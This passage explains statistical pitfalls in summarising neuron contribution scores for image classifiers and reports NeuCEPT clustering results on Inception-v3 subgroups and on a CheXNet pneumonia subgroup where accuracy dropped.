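The mean absolute value reveals B but ranks D, which does nothing, above A. Using more images doesn't fix this, because positive and negative errors can't cancel once their signs are removed. The problem affects scores that involve random sampling, such as estimated Shapley values. One remedy is to measure the effect on each image twice with independent errors, multiply the two results and average the products. This estimates the mean squared effect, which is 1 for A, 9 for B, 8 for C and 0 for D.

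Separate means for each class reveal B without inflating D, but they require labels and leave fewer images per average. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so random errors in a class mean are about 32 times as large as in a mean over all 50,000. Class means also hide differences within a class, such as C's large effect on a few cats.

Percentiles show the range of B's effects but miss C completely and make D look much like B. The neurons' percentiles also don't generally sum to the logit's percentile. If each of three neurons adds 3 to the logit on a different third of the images, the logit is always 3, but each neuron's median contribution is zero.

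Another option is to cluster the images by their scores and average within each cluster. This needs no labels and can separate the cats that activate C from the rest. But clustering also finds groups in noise, so the clusters need checking against new measurements. For example, splitting D's scores into two clusters gives averages of about 1.6 and −1.6.

### Subgroups within a class

Vu and colleagues clustered images by the activations of the neurons that NeuCEPT selects. In Inception-v3, they divided the goldfish images into four clusters and found that neuron 322 in a late layer was active in one cluster but not in another. One of these two clusters showed a single fish and the other showed a shoal. For bees, neuron 305 separated images of a single bee from images dominated by flowers. Neither neuron was among the most active for its class, so a ranking by average activation would have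 missed both.

Vu and colleagues argue that attribution methods would normally miss such neurons too, but this example compares neurons only by activation. A neuron with a low average activation can still have a large average contribution if its outgoing weight is large. To test whether the network uses the difference between single fish and shoals, one could remove neuron 322 and compare how far the goldfish logit falls for each. Clustering contributions instead of activations would also help. Melander and colleagues' 2026 search for channels that act together already starts from contributions.

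Vu and colleagues applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Overall, 60.6% of its pneumonia predictions were correct, but the figure was 91.3% in one subgroup of 180 images and 36.7% in another of 150, a gap far too large to be chance. In the unreliable subgroup, the network's heatmaps highlighted the edge of the image instead of the lungs.
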